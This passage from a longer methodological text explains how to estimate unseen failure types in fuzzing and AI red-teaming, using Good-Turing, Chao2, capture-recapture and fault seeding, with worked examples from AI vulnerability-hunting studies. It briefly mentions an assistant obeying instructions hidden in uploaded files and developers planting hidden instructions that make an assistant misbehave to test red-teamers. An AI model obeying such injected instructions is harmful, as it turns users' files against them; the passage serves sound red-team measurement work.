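Researchers often count blocks of code instead of whole paths, and a single input can run thousands of blocks. Dividing the number of singletons by the number of inputs then estimates how many new blocks the next input will reach on average, which can be far higher than the chance that it reaches any new block. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary program that has a rarely visited section about 1,000 blocks long. After 99 inputs there are four singletons,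 and the Good-Turing estimate is 0.04. The 100th input enters the long section and raises the number of singletons to 1,021, so the estimate jumps to 10.21, which can't be a probability.

The remedy is to count the inputs that contain at least one singleton, however many singletons each contains:

estimated chance of new behaviour = inputs containing a singleton / all inputs

In the example, this number rises from two to three, and the estimate rises from 0.02 to 0.03. The formula comes from Ma and Chao, who had in mind a form of Chinese poem with four lines of seven characters, in which certain characters tend to appear together to rhyme. Lee and Böhme adapted it so that a fuzzer can update the count as it runs, without storing which blocks each input reached.

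They tested the new estimator on eight real programs, with 20 runs of 24 hours each and the fuzzer's learning switched off. To measure the true chance of reaching new code at any moment, they generated as many inputs again and counted those that reached new code. The new estimator's error was typically about a fifth of Good-Turing's. In one run on Freetype2, a font library, there were 425 singletons after 24 hours, but only 59 inputs contained them. When the fuzzer then generated as many inputs as it had in those 24 hours, 58 of them reached new code.

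The difference affects when a team stops. For the database program SQLite, the chance of new behaviour fell to one in a thousand after 6.4 minutes on average. The new estimate reached that level after 7.2 minutes and the Good-Turing estimate after 356 minutes. On the image library Libpng, the new method's error was only 5% smaller than Good-Turing's, because few singletons shared an input.

Both methods still estimated the chance of finding a bug poorly. In four programs with known crashes, the new method's average error was 39 to 348 times the true chance, compared with 124 to 3,557 times for Good-Turing. New code usually contains no bug, so even an accurate estimate of the chance of reaching it would overstate the chance of finding a bug.

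For a red team, the equivalent of an input is a conversation or a session. In the earlier invented example, 21 failure types were singletons, meaning each appeared in only one session. If the team held 100 sessions and those 21 types came from 14 of them, the team should find 0.21 new types on average in the next session, but the chance of finding any is about 14%.

### Fuzzers that learn from their results

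Blackbox fuzzers generate inputs without using the results of earlier ones. Greybox fuzzers such as AFL keep any input that reaches new code as a seed, which they alter to create later inputs. Liyanage (2021) explains in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* that each added seed changes the distribution of later inputs.

In greybox fuzzing, the probability of discovering a particular bug rises during the campaign, so estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this error adaptive bias. If an engineer stops once the estimated risk falls to an acceptable level, the campaign might have needed to run orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that far.

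This is the opposite of the error in the SQLite test, where the fuzzer did not learn and Good-Turing was too high. The earlier AFL campaign shows how learning can make an estimate wrong. Shortly before the six-hour mark, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000, and then it rose suddenly. Code coverage can jump in the same way. Ten minutes into the campaign, AFL had run 70.5% of the program's statements, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

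A red team can make a similar jump. The invented team's 201st failure might be the first to show that the assistant obeys instructions hidden in uploaded files. The Good-Turing estimate rises only from 9.0% to 9.5%. But if half of the next failures come from files, and nearly all of those are new types at first, the chance of a new type is now more than 50%.

Böhme and colleagues proposed two kinds of correction. The Reset estimator counts singletons only among inputs generated since the fuzzer last added a seed, or since one of the last few additions. The Mean Local estimator averages separate Good-Turing estimates for each seed, weighting each by how often the fuzzer now chooses that seed.

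A red team can apply the second idea to attack styles:

| Attack style | Failures | Singletons | Estimated chance of a new type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 120 | 3 | 2.5% |
| Foreign languages | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Uploaded files | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| All | 200 | 18 | 9% |

The 9% is right only if the mix of failures stays the same. If half of the next failures come from uploaded files and a quarter from each of the other styles, the weighted average is 26%. That figure is still based on only 20 failures from uploaded files, and it can't account for a style that nobody has thought of yet.

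When Lee and Böhme tried these corrections on greybox campaigns with the same eight programs, Reset was on average too low by a factor of about 2,600, and Mean Local was too high by a factor of about 70. Part of Reset's error may come from its formula, which as printed divides the recent singletons by the number of inputs in the whole campaign instead of the number of recent inputs. Mean Local gives a high default value to seeds that the fuzzer has not used yet, and a fast-learning fuzzer has many of those. Replacing singletons with inputs that contain singletons reduced Mean Local's error to a factor of about 33, and to little more than two for SQLite. An estimate that is too high wastes testing time, but this is usually less harmful than stopping too early.

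*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes another correction that ecologists use for adaptive searches. In adaptive cluster sampling, a researcher who finds a rare animal also searches the neighbouring plots. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator then weights each find by one divided by the probability that the survey would include it. An automated red-teamer that records the probability of each choice could use similar weights, but a human tester can't say how likely they were to think of an idea. The weights also apply only to failure types that the team has found.

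Waiting is a simpler remedy. Böhme argues that adaptive bias fades, because a fuzzer that has stopped finding new behaviour keeps reusing the same seeds and so behaves like a blackbox fuzzer. Other researchers have proposed that the bias is negligible once singletons and doubletons are equal in number. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this by running each fuzzer from the same seeds with and without feedback and comparing the two estimates of the total.

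The proposal has a proof for equally common types. If each type has turned up twice on average, the expected numbers of singletons and doubletons are about equal, and there are half as many unseen types as singletons. When types are not equally common, a thousand very rare ones could be missing without affecting either count. The invented team, with 18 singletons and eight doubletons, hasn't reached the point where the two counts are equal. Human testers can also have a new idea after a long period without finding anything new, so their adaptive bias may not fade.

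### Theory for dependent sequences

Mathematicians have studied a milder form of dependence in Markov chains, where each observation depends on the one before it. Earlier work found conditions under which Good-Turing works on these chains, but *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) describes those conditions as restrictive.

Good-Turing can fail on a "sticky" chain, which resembles a tester who keeps using the same trick. With probability 1 − p, the next failure has the same type as the last one, and with probability p it is a fresh random draw. A failure can be a singleton only if its neighbours are of different types, so the Good-Turing estimate is at most p on average, whatever the true missing mass.

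If p is 0.1 and the system has 10,000 equally common types, 200 failures contain only about 21 fresh draws. The true missing mass is 99.8%, while the Good-Turing estimate averages about 1%. More data doesn't correct the estimate while the types still far outnumber the failures. After 2,000 failures, the missing mass is 98% and the estimate is still about 1%.

The solution in Pananjady and colleagues is called windowed Good-Turing, or WingIt. Where Good-Turing compares each failure with the whole of the rest of the record, WingIt leaves out the failures just before and after it:

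estimated missing mass = share of failures whose type does not appear outside the window

In the sticky example, ignoring the 49 failures on either side raises the estimate from about 1% to about 99%. A window that wide works because the same type rarely occurs 50 times in a row when p is 0.1.

Pananjady and colleagues proved that the mean squared error of WingIt is roughly proportional to the mixing time divided by the number of failures, n. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the starting point has little influence, and in this example it is between 5 and 20. With 200 failures, the typical error is therefore 16 to 32 percentage points, ignoring a logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant. In the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than the logarithmic factor and a constant.

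Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady (2025), in *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency*, extended the method to a wider class of sequences and to types seen once, twice or more. One of their examples is a source that sometimes repeats an independent draw several times, much as a tester sometimes resends a successful prompt. Their error limit shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data.

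These results apply better to testers who repeat themselves than to testers who search. They assume a single long-run distribution, but a team that learns keeps changing the distribution it samples from. They also require the influence of each observation to fade quickly, but testers can remember a failure they found for the whole campaign. The results therefore don't apply to a tester who never returns to a known failure type.

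WingIt also estimates the chance that a fresh, independent failure would be of a new type, not the chance that the next failure in the sequence will be. In the sticky example, the first chance is 99.8% and the second is only about 10%, because the tester will probably repeat the last trick. Neither paper estimates the number of unseen types, so Chao's formula has no corresponding repair.

### Designing a campaign that can support an estimate

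No correction reliably undoes the effects of a search, so a team that wants an estimate should plan for it in advance. The most useful step is to set aside part of the budget for a randomised arm, a series of independent attempts made alongside the main search without using its results.

For example, the team could list 20 attack methods, 30 harmful requests and five languages before testing starts. For each attempt, a program picks one of each at random, with repeat combinations allowed, and opens a new conversation. The team doesn't change the lists in response to the results, and it withholds those results from the main search until that search has finished. The random jailbreaks in Timm and colleagues' leaderboard come close to this, as does Attanayake and colleagues' plan to also run each fuzzer without feedback.

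The usual formulas apply to the arm's own failures. These failures also provide a check on the main search's list that is valid however the searchers behaved. Suppose the main search found 40 types and the arm found 50 failures, six of which fit none of the 40. The chance that a random failure's type is missing from the list is then about 12%. Because the list was fixed before anyone compared it with the arm's failures, this is an ordinary proportion, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 24%. The same judge should sort both sets of failures without knowing which set each failure came from.

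If 2% of random attempts succeed, finding 50 failures takes about 2,500 attempts, half of the invented team's budget. A program can make that many attempts, but people often can't. The random arm will also rarely find failures that take several steps of learning, so its 12% describes random attacks from those lists, not what a persistent attacker could discover. The list of known types should therefore come from the main search and the estimate from the random arm.

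The team should also log every repeat. In the table above, recording only first finds raised the estimated total from 60 to 800. Each entry should record the time, tester and session, and deliberate follow-ups should link to the earlier attempt. An analyst can then exclude follow-ups from the frequency counts and keep independent repeats. In the earlier example, excluding the 12 variations would restore the 18 singletons.

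The stopping rule should be a fixed number of attempts or hours, written down before testing begins. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee et al., 2024) considers a policy of stopping when a fuzzer's discovery rate falls below a threshold, such as ten new code branches in 15 minutes. Such a rule is a sensible way to save money, but a red team that uses one should not base its estimate on the slow period that triggered it. The team can then run a further fixed-size block of independent attempts, with the size chosen in advance, and calculate the chance of a new type from that block.

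If the team has only the data from its main search, it can still divide the search into phases, starting a new one whenever it adopts a new attack style or the developer changes the model. The estimate for the latest phase is the number of failures in it whose type occurred only once in the whole campaign, divided by the number of failures in that phase. If nine of the invented team's 18 singletons came from its last 50 failures, the estimate for that phase is 18%, twice the figure for the whole campaign. The margin of error is at least 11 percentage points either way, and the estimate holds only while the team keeps testing as it did in that phase.

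## Using the overlap between independent testers or runs

If several testers work separately, there are probably few failure types left to find when their lists of failure types nearly match, and many when the lists hardly overlap. Using this overlap to estimate how many types remain is called capture-recapture, and it requires only incidence data, a record of which testers found each type.

In incidence data, each failure type counts at most once per tester, so a tester who follows up a find with variations no longer turns a singleton into a doubleton. Sharing still distorts the counts, because a colleague who reproduces a shared attack counts as a second, independent finder.

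### Two testers

Dan Geer's column for USENIX explains the method with frogs in a pond. A biologist catches some frogs, marks and releases them, then catches a second sample and counts the marked ones. Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* applies the same idea to two parties who search for bugs independently.

Suppose that the invented team worked as two groups that didn't talk to each other. Group A found 30 of the 40 failure types, group B found 24, and 14 were on both lists. A therefore found 14 of B's 24 types, or 58%. If A was equally good at finding the types that B missed, A's 30 types are 58% of the total, which must be about 51. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

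total = (A's types × B's types) / types found by both = 30 × 24/14 = 51.4

The number of unseen types can also be calculated directly by multiplying the 16 types that only A found by the 10 that only B found, then dividing by the 14 that both found, which gives 11.4.

The estimate is unstable when the overlap is small. If two testers find six and five types with one in common, it is 30, and a second type in common would halve it to 15. With no overlap it is undefined. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction in 1951:

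total = (A's types + 1)(B's types + 1)/(types found by both + 1) − 1

This gives 20 instead of 30 in the small example, and 13 instead of 15 after the second match. For the two groups it gives 50.7, with a standard error of about 6. A rough 95% interval therefore runs from 40, the number of types already found, to 62.

### Several testers

Chao2 extends the idea to any number of testers. Let Q1 be the number of types that exactly one tester found, Q2 the number that exactly two found, and T the number of testers. Then

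unseen types ≥ [(T − 1)/T] · Q1²/(2·Q2)

The proof is the same as for Chao1, with testers in place of failures. The result is again a lower bound if some types are easier to find than others. The testers should be independent and about equally good.

Suppose the two groups had five testers in all, and that 24 of the 40 types were found by one tester, nine by two, four by three, two by four and one by all five. Chao2 adds 0.8 × 24²/18 = 25.6 types, for a total of about 66. The bias-corrected form, which replaces Q1² with Q1(Q1 − 1) and Q2 with Q2 + 1, gives 62. Q1 is higher than the 18 singletons in the original record because six types were found more than once, but each by only one tester.

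The factor (T − 1)/T had a negligible effect with 200 failures, but it matters here because it is 0.8 for five testers, 0.67 for three and 0.5 for two. If groups A and B are treated as the only two testers, Chao2 gives 52, slightly above Lincoln-Petersen's 51. The two formulas agree if both testers find the same number of types. Otherwise Chao2 is higher, because it does not account for differences in skill between testers.

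### Three models and 121 security issues

In November 2026 the security company Echo published a comparison of three AI models that had searched the same open-source code for vulnerabilities. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic. According to Echo's press release, carried by IT Business Net as *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), the models reported 446 potential findings, and filtering reduced these to 121 distinct issues. Of the 121, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

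With Q1 = 100, Q2 = 20 and T = 3, Chao2 adds (2/3) × 100²/40 = 167 unseen issues, for a total of about 288 (278 with the bias correction). By this estimate, the three models together found about 42% of the issues that models like them could report. A fourth model of the same kind should add about 28 new issues. The 95% interval for the total, calculated as for Chao1, is about 213 to 423, but it accounts only for chance variation in Q1 and Q2.

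There are several reasons to distrust the estimate of 288, some suggesting it is too low and others too high. One is that the 121 issues come from three separate projects, which Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, identifies as two Maven libraries (Java) and one npm package (JavaScript). Adding up separate estimates for the projects can never give less than the pooled estimate, and it gives more if the ratio of Q1 to Q2 differs between them. Echo's announcement doesn't break the overlap down by project.

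Many of the issues may also not be real. Echo tried to exploit the 55 issues that the models had rated High or Critical. Smith (2026) reports in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* that 31 kept their rating, 11 worked but did less damage than claimed, and 13 did not work at all. GLM-5.3, one of the models under test, wrote the exploits. False alarms inflate the estimate most if only one model raises them. Statisticians call such a surplus of types seen once "one-inflation". *A modification of Chao’s lower bound estimator in the case of one-inflation*, by Böhning, Kaskasamkul and van der Heijden, proposes a version of Chao's estimator for this case.

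The count also depends on recognizing when two models have described the same issue. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), a study of AI agents' logs, matching records by their effects instead of by exact IDs cut interval reliability from about 95% to 89% in one environment and to 40% in another. Security issues and failure types have no exact IDs, so a judge has to match them by description.

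The table shows how far Chao2's total moves under different assumptions about Echo's counts:

| Assumption | Distinct issues | Found by one model | Found by two | Chao2's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as published | 121 | 100 | 20 | 288 |
| The 13 issues that did not work were all found by one model, and are removed | 108 | 87 | 20 | 234 |
| Untested issues fail at the same rate, so 29 are removed | 92 | 71 | 20 | 176 |
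| Five pairs of one-model issues are really the same issue | 116 | 90 | 25 | 224 |
| Projects estimated separately, with one-model and two-model counts of 50 and 5, 30 and 10, and 20 and 5 | 121 | 100 | 20 | 344 |

The models also differ in strength. Mythos had the most validated findings overall, and GPT-5.6 Sol led on one project. Such differences affect the Chao2 estimate only modestly. If all issues were equally easy to find and one model had twice the others' odds of finding each, Chao2 would overestimate the number of unseen issues by about 7%. The effect is larger when models tend to look in different places. Smith describes a flaw that only Mythos caught. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for a different kind of attack.

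Each model also ran only once per project, so the low overlap may reflect chance as much as differences between the models. A second run of GLM-5.3 might have opened the file the first run skipped. Tal and colleagues found that half the reports outside their reference list appeared in only one of five identical runs.

Finally, Echo has an interest in low overlap, since its product runs several models together. It is withholding the projects' names until maintainers have dealt with the flaws, so outsiders can't yet check how it matched and filtered the findings. Filtering cut the number of findings flagged by all three models from eight to one. If the other seven were false alarms, agreement among the models was a poor sign that a finding was real.

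### Ten runs of the same system

Running one system repeatedly gives a very different pattern. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes BugStone-E2E, an IBM Research system that learns rules from past security fixes and looks for code that breaks them. It lists every place in a program that matches a rule, removes those that simple checks show to be harmless, and uses a language model to judge the rest.

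Wu and colleagues ran the system ten times on an old version of Pillow, a Python library for handling images. Every run gave the model, gpt-5-mini, the same 8,115 candidates. Each run reported between 125 and 147 locations as buggy, and the ten runs together reported 243 different locations. Of these, 56 appeared in all ten runs and 55 in only one.

| | Echo | BugStone-E2E on Pillow |
|---|---|---|
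| Searches compared | Three models, one run each per project | Ten runs of one model |
| Distinct findings | 121 | 243 |
| Found in one search only | 100 (83%) | 55 (23%) |
| Found in every search | 1 (1%) | 56 (23%) |
| Chao2's total | 288 | 302 |
| Share found, by Chao2 | 42% | 80% |

Based on the averages that Wu and colleagues report, three BugStone-E2E runs would have found about 184 locations, about 54 of them (29%) in only one run. That share is still far below Echo's 83%, so having ten runs instead of three does not fully explain the difference.

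Later runs added fewer new locations. On average, the second run added 32, the third 18 and the tenth 5.5. Chao2 implies that an eleventh would add about five.

Chao2's total of 302 estimates how many locations this system would ever report as buggy if someone kept rerunning the model on the same candidates. Wu and colleagues point out that it does not estimate how many vulnerabilities Pillow contains. The runs stopped before the stage that tests whether a reported bug is real. When a run missed a location that another run had reported, 97.6% of the time it was because the model had judged the same code harmless. If only one run reported a location, the model therefore judged it harmless in almost all of the other nine, and some of those judgments may have been right.

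The locations are not independent either. The system gives the model candidates in small batches, and changes in the model's judgments tended to affect several candidates in a batch at once. This makes the counts vary more by chance than the usual Chao2 interval allows for.

### Vulnerabilities that no rerun could find

Pillow's developers later disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities that were already present in the old version. Wu and colleagues checked what had happened to each:

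| Outcome | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Never listed as a candidate | 14 |
| Listed, then removed by the simple checks | 2 |
| Reached the model and reported in at least one of ten runs | 4 |
| Reached the model but never reported | 1 |

The system never listed 14 of the vulnerabilities, and it had no rule for the kind of flaw involved in eight of those. Only the last stage, where the model gives its verdict, varied from run to run. The 16 vulnerabilities lost before that stage were therefore unreachable types, which more runs would not have found.

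The Chao2 estimate implies that the ten runs had found 80% of what the system could report, but they had found only four of the 21 known vulnerabilities (19%). Both figures can be correct, because the richness that Chao2 estimates includes only what the testing process can produce. A reader who took 80% as the share of Pillow's vulnerabilities found would be badly wrong, and could not discover the error from the records of the ten runs.

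The one vulnerability that reached the model but was never reported is harder to classify, because the model may be unable to find it or may just find it rarely. A flaw that the model reports in one run out of ten, on average, has a 35% chance of going unreported in ten independent runs.

Changing the model would not have helped much. Wu and colleagues gave the same 8,115 candidates to six other models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The ten gpt-5-mini runs had already reported nearly everything these models found, and no model added more than four locations. This also suggests that Echo's models overlapped so little because they could choose which parts of the code to examine, whereas BugStone-E2E gave every model the same list.

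Testers on a red team often share parts of their process. If five testers all work from the same list of 30 harmful requests, or send their prompts through the same text-only chat window, none of them can find a failure that requires a different request or an uploaded file. The failures they find may overlap closely, and the Chao2 estimate of how many failure types remain unfound will then be low.

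### How shared strengths and divided work change the estimate

Testers can be dependent even if they never communicate, because some types are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone. Suppose that a system has 100 failure types and that each of two testers finds half of them. The expected results depend on which half:

| How the testers search | Actual total | Found by both | Found by either | Lincoln-Petersen total |
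|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a 50% chance of finding any type | 100 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Both find 80% of the same 50 types and 20% of the rest | 100 | 34 | 66 | 74 |
| Each finds 80% of the 50 types the other is weak on, and 20% of the rest | 100 | 16 | 84 | 156 |
| As in the first row, with 50 more types that neither can find | 150 | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Shared strengths and blind spots raise the overlap and lower the estimate. Dividing the work does the opposite. In the third row, the testers find the most types of any pair, but their estimate makes the search look the least complete. Assigning one tester to role play and another to foreign languages is a good use of time, but the team can't then use their overlap to estimate the total.

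An analyst can't tell from two testers' lists alone whether their findings are dependent. The lists give three counts (types found by A only, by B only and by both), and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate uses all three even when it assumes independence, so no data are left to test that assumption. With three or more testers, an analyst can estimate how strongly each pair's findings depend on each other, but only by assuming something about the types that all the testers missed.

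A second experiment by Wu and colleagues shows how large the error can be. They tested systems on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, using 64 vulnerabilities that its developers disclosed later. Two configurations of BugStone-E2E together found 35, and three systems from other organisations added eight, so all five missed 21. If the two BugStone-E2E configurations count as one tester and the other three systems as a second, the second tester found between 22 and 40 vulnerabilities, because the best of its three systems found 22 and their separate totals add up to 40. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is therefore between 44 and 55, and the estimate of the number missed is between 1 and 12 instead of 21.

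Four of the 21 were in hand-written assembly code and a header file that none of the systems could parse. Another that all five missed arises only when the program reuses a number across successive encrypted messages. None of BugStone-E2E's rules can describe such a flaw, because each one matches a dangerous operation at one place in the code.

### Do different models find the same easy bugs?

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small, inexpensive models on 95 known vulnerabilities in eight projects. Each model searched for each vulnerability four times. Together, one search by each of the four best models found 68 of the 95 on average, while four searches by the best single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65. The mixed group did better even though three of its members were weaker than Luna, which suggests that the models miss somewhat different vulnerabilities. However,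 the advantage is small, and the paper describes the comparison as exploratory.

The models tended to miss the same vulnerabilities. When they also received a short briefing about the code, all ten models found 21 vulnerabilities and all ten missed another 11, even after 40 searches. If the vulnerabilities had all been equally hard to find and the models independent, their individual scores would predict about 0.2 vulnerabilities found by all ten and 0.03 found by none. Nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C programs, while 18 of the 21 that every model found were in JavaScript or PHP.

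Without the briefing, there were 16 vulnerabilities that no model found. Changing the procedure therefore let the models find some of them, as a new search method can for a red team.

HoF-Bench probably understates the shared blind spots. The security company AISLE built it from vulnerabilities that its own AI systems had discovered, so it omits any that those systems can't find. The models also received the files that contained each vulnerability, so they did not have to find those files themselves.

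Repeated searches by one system also share that system's particular weaknesses. Simecek and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for each system's strength and each vulnerability's difficulty, and repeated searches by the same system for the same vulnerability were still more alike than independent trials would be. Chao2 applied to such repeats estimates what that system can find.

Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, studied ordinary bugs instead of security flaws. They collected 2,457 bugs that human maintainers had fixed in 20 open-source projects over 18 months, then asked AI agents to search the code from before the fixes. To see whether agents find the same bugs, they grouped the bugs by how many of nine GPT-5.6 Luna runs had found each one. Other models found 87% of the bugs that all nine runs had found, but only 5% of those that no run had found. If the other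 models had picked bugs at random within each category of bug, they would have found 12% to 17% of every group.

This shows that these models do tend to find the same easy bugs, and that their agreement can be very misleading. Suppose one tester's list is the bugs that all nine Luna runs found, and a second model finds 15% of the 2,457 bugs, or about 370, including 87% of that list. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is then 370/0.87, or about 425, less than a fifth of the true number. This case is extreme because the first list includes only bugs that Luna finds every time, but the estimate will also be too low for any two models that tend to find easy bugs.

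The estimated total depends more on the choice of second tester than on the choice of formula. An average Luna run reported 2,774 findings, and 57% of them also appeared in another Luna run, which gives a Lincoln-Petersen total of about 4,900. Using the maintainers as the second tester raises the total to about 36,500 (2,774/0.076), because Luna's run contained only 7.6% of their 2,457 bugs.

Neither figure is a good estimate of the number of bugs. Two runs of the same model tend to find the same bugs, so 4,900 is probably too low. Agents more often reported faulty arithmetic and comparisons, while maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some kind of valid input. This difference reduces the overlap between them, so 36,500 may be too high. Some of Luna's findings are also false alarms. There may be no useful finite total, since Paina and colleagues found that the agents' findings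 fit a model with a stable core of findings and an infinite supply of rare ones.

### Experience from software inspection

Software engineers have used capture-recapture for over 30 years to estimate how many defects human reviewers have missed. Several reviewers read the same design or code separately, and the estimate is based on the overlap between their lists of defects. Stephen Eick and colleagues applied the method to software designs in 1992, and Håkan Petersson and colleagues reviewed a decade of research on it in 2004. Theodoro cites both for the conclusion that the method fails when reviewers are not independent.

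*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compared several models and found that none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates could be much too low. It recommends a jackknife estimator that accounts for some defects being easier to find than others.

BugStone-E2E's runs show the same weakness when only three are used. From the average counts after three runs, Chao2 would have estimated a total of about 207 issues and the first-order jackknife about 220, but the next seven runs raised the number actually found to 243. Echo's study had only three testers, and for its data the first-order jackknife gives 188 and Chao2 gives 288, so with this few testers the choice of formula alone can change the estimate by 100 issues.

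Daishiro Hirashima's preprint *VSAT* (2026) applies the method to security audits by language models. It estimates how complete an audit of a web application is by treating each of several audit "lenses" as a separate tester. If each lens directs the model to a different kind of flaw, the lenses overlap less, which raises the estimated total number of flaws. But if the same model is behind every lens, they also share its blind spots, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The overlap alone can't show which effect is stronger.

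A red team that wants to use overlap should therefore have at least four testers search the same area for the same length of time, without sharing findings until all of them have finished. People with different backgrounds, or AI systems with different tools and starting prompts, are less likely to miss the same failures than copies of one system are. One judge should then sort the pooled failures into types without seeing who found them. The report should give the number of types found by exactly one tester, by exactly two and so on, and list whatever all the testers had in common, such as the language, the interface, the list of requests and the judge. If any of these shared conditions rules out a type of failure, that type is unreachable, even if the testers' lists match perfectly.

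## Checking the estimate and wording the claim

Before publishing its estimates, a red team can test them against its existing record and against failures it has planted.

### Predicting the second half of the campaign

Suppose the invented team's first 100 failures included 28 types, 16 of them seen once and five seen twice, the same counts as model B's in the earlier comparison. Chao's formula predicts 40 types after 200 failures, which is what the team found. The Good-Turing estimate after the first 100 is 16%, so about 16 of the next 100 failures should be of types not seen in the first 100.

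In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) suggests comparing predictions with later finds in this way. This lets software testers, unlike ecologists, measure the bias of an adaptive search while it is still running. But in a small sample, the check detects only large errors. Here chance alone could put the share of new-type failures in the second half anywhere from 4% to 28%. A share of 40% would probably mean that something had changed. The testers might have learned, the developer might have updated the assistant, or the judge might have begun to sort failures into finer types.

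The team has to keep the failures in chronological order for this check, because shuffling them would hide any change over time. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* shuffled its data and also used held-out data to choose a setting for its formula. A team that chooses a setting this way needs a third part of the record to test it.

Good-Turing estimates were too low in a very large test of this kind. *Forking* (2026) used about 50 million tokens of text to estimate how often a given context would continue in a way not seen before, then measured this on a second batch of about the same size. The estimates did track how the chance varies with the frequency of the context. Splitting the first batch in two gave a similar error, so differences between the batches were not the only cause. The paper also points to a lack of independence in natural text. A phrase that appears once in a document tends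 to appear again, much as a tester repeats a trick that worked.

### Leaving out one tester

With incidence data, the team can leave out one tester and predict from the other lists how many types only that tester found. If Q0 is Chao2's estimate of the number of unseen types from the remaining T testers, then

expected new types from one more tester = Q0·Q1/(T·Q0 + Q1)

In the five-tester version of the campaign, 24 types had a single finder, an average of 4.8 per tester. For an average set of four testers, the formula predicts that a fifth would find 4.6 new types. The agreement means little because both figures come from the same record, but the comparison can still reveal an unusual tester. Suppose that one tester was the only finder of 12 types, and that among the other four, 15 types had one finder and eight had two. From the record of those four, the formula predicts that the fifth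 would find about three new types, not 12. The fifth tester may have searched a different area, raised false alarms or described failures in more detail. The team can find out by reading the 12 transcripts.

This check can't detect a blind spot that all the testers share. The ten BugStone-E2E runs would pass it, although they found only four of 21 known vulnerabilities.

### Simulating systems with a known answer

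The team can also build artificial systems with a known number of failure types and check whether its formulas recover that number. The systems should produce records like the team's own but differ in how many rare types they have, as the hypothetical systems with 60 and 100 types do. To measure how reliable its 95% intervals are, the team draws 200 failures from each system thousands of times and counts how often the intervals contain the true value. The simulation can also include the judge's error rate and the testers' habit of following up on successes.

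Resampling the team's own 200 failures is no substitute, because a resample contains about 32 of the 40 types on average and never a new one.

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* tested nine models by asking each one 1,000 times to describe an application of language models and 1,000 times to invent a dream job. In each task, seven of the nine had given an estimated 21% to 24% of their possible answers, which the paper suggests is a common tendency among language models. But the similar percentages may come from KnowSum's formula, which levels off whatever the data, instead of from the models. For example, an artificial source could have infinitely many possible answers, with probabilities following a power law that makes 65% of the observed answers singletons. With k = 8, the formula would estimate that this source had given 23% of its answers, when the true share is zero.

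If a model takes little compute to run, brute force can supply the known answer. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran small language models on about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure how often certain outputs occurred. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 model calls. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, so plain sampling with that budget would usually have produced none of these outputs. Searching for inputs that cause the output, and then correcting for the search, gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both methods beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four kinds of input and finalised them before testing on four others.

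### Planting known failures

Harlan Mills described fault seeding in a 1972 IBM report. As *Software Quality* explains it, one member of the test team deliberately inserts a known number of faults, and the others look for as many faults as they can. If they find the same share of the planted faults as of the real ones, then

total real faults = real faults found × planted faults / planted faults found

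Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, calls the share of planted faults that testers find the "seed-discovery effectiveness" and notes that the testers must not know about the planting.

The developer of a chat assistant could plant failures by adding hidden instructions that make it misbehave on certain requests. Suppose the developer plants 20 failure types and the invented team finds 12 of them, or 60%. If the team also found 60% of the real types, the 40 it found imply a total of 40/0.6, or about 67. With only 20 planted types, the 95% interval for the 60% runs from 39% to 78%, which gives totals from 51 to 103. If the planted types were twice as easy to find as the real ones, the team found only 30% of the real types, and the estimated total is 133.

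*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested how comparable planted errors are to a program's own errors. The researchers planted errors in 17 independently written Pascal programs that did the same job, which gave 408 versions with one planted error each. Both kinds of error ranged from easy to arbitrarily hard to find, and the researchers took this as support for comparing them. But a similar range of difficulty doesn't guarantee that 20 particular planted failures are as hard to find, on average, as one assistant's real failures.

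Planting is more useful for testing the judge. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight point out in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* that most reliability analyses assume testers notice every failure, which is rarely true in practice. The developer can tell from the logs which planted failures the team triggered. If the team triggered 15 of the 20 and the judge recognized 12, the judge missed a fifth of the triggered failures. The developer has to keep the planted failures out of the frequency counts and remove them before release.

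### What no check on the record can reveal

A team's estimates can pass all these checks and still miss most of the ways the system can fail. Böhme's example is a program that tests Android apps but can't generate system events such as a low battery. It will never find a failure that depends on such an event, and its record won't show the gap. A judge who reads only the assistant's replies will likewise overlook harm done through a tool. Planting a failure of that kind can expose the problem, but only if someone thinks to do it. The record also can't reveal a thousand types that together make up 0.5% of failures, or show whether users will behave like the testers.

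### From the campaign to use after release

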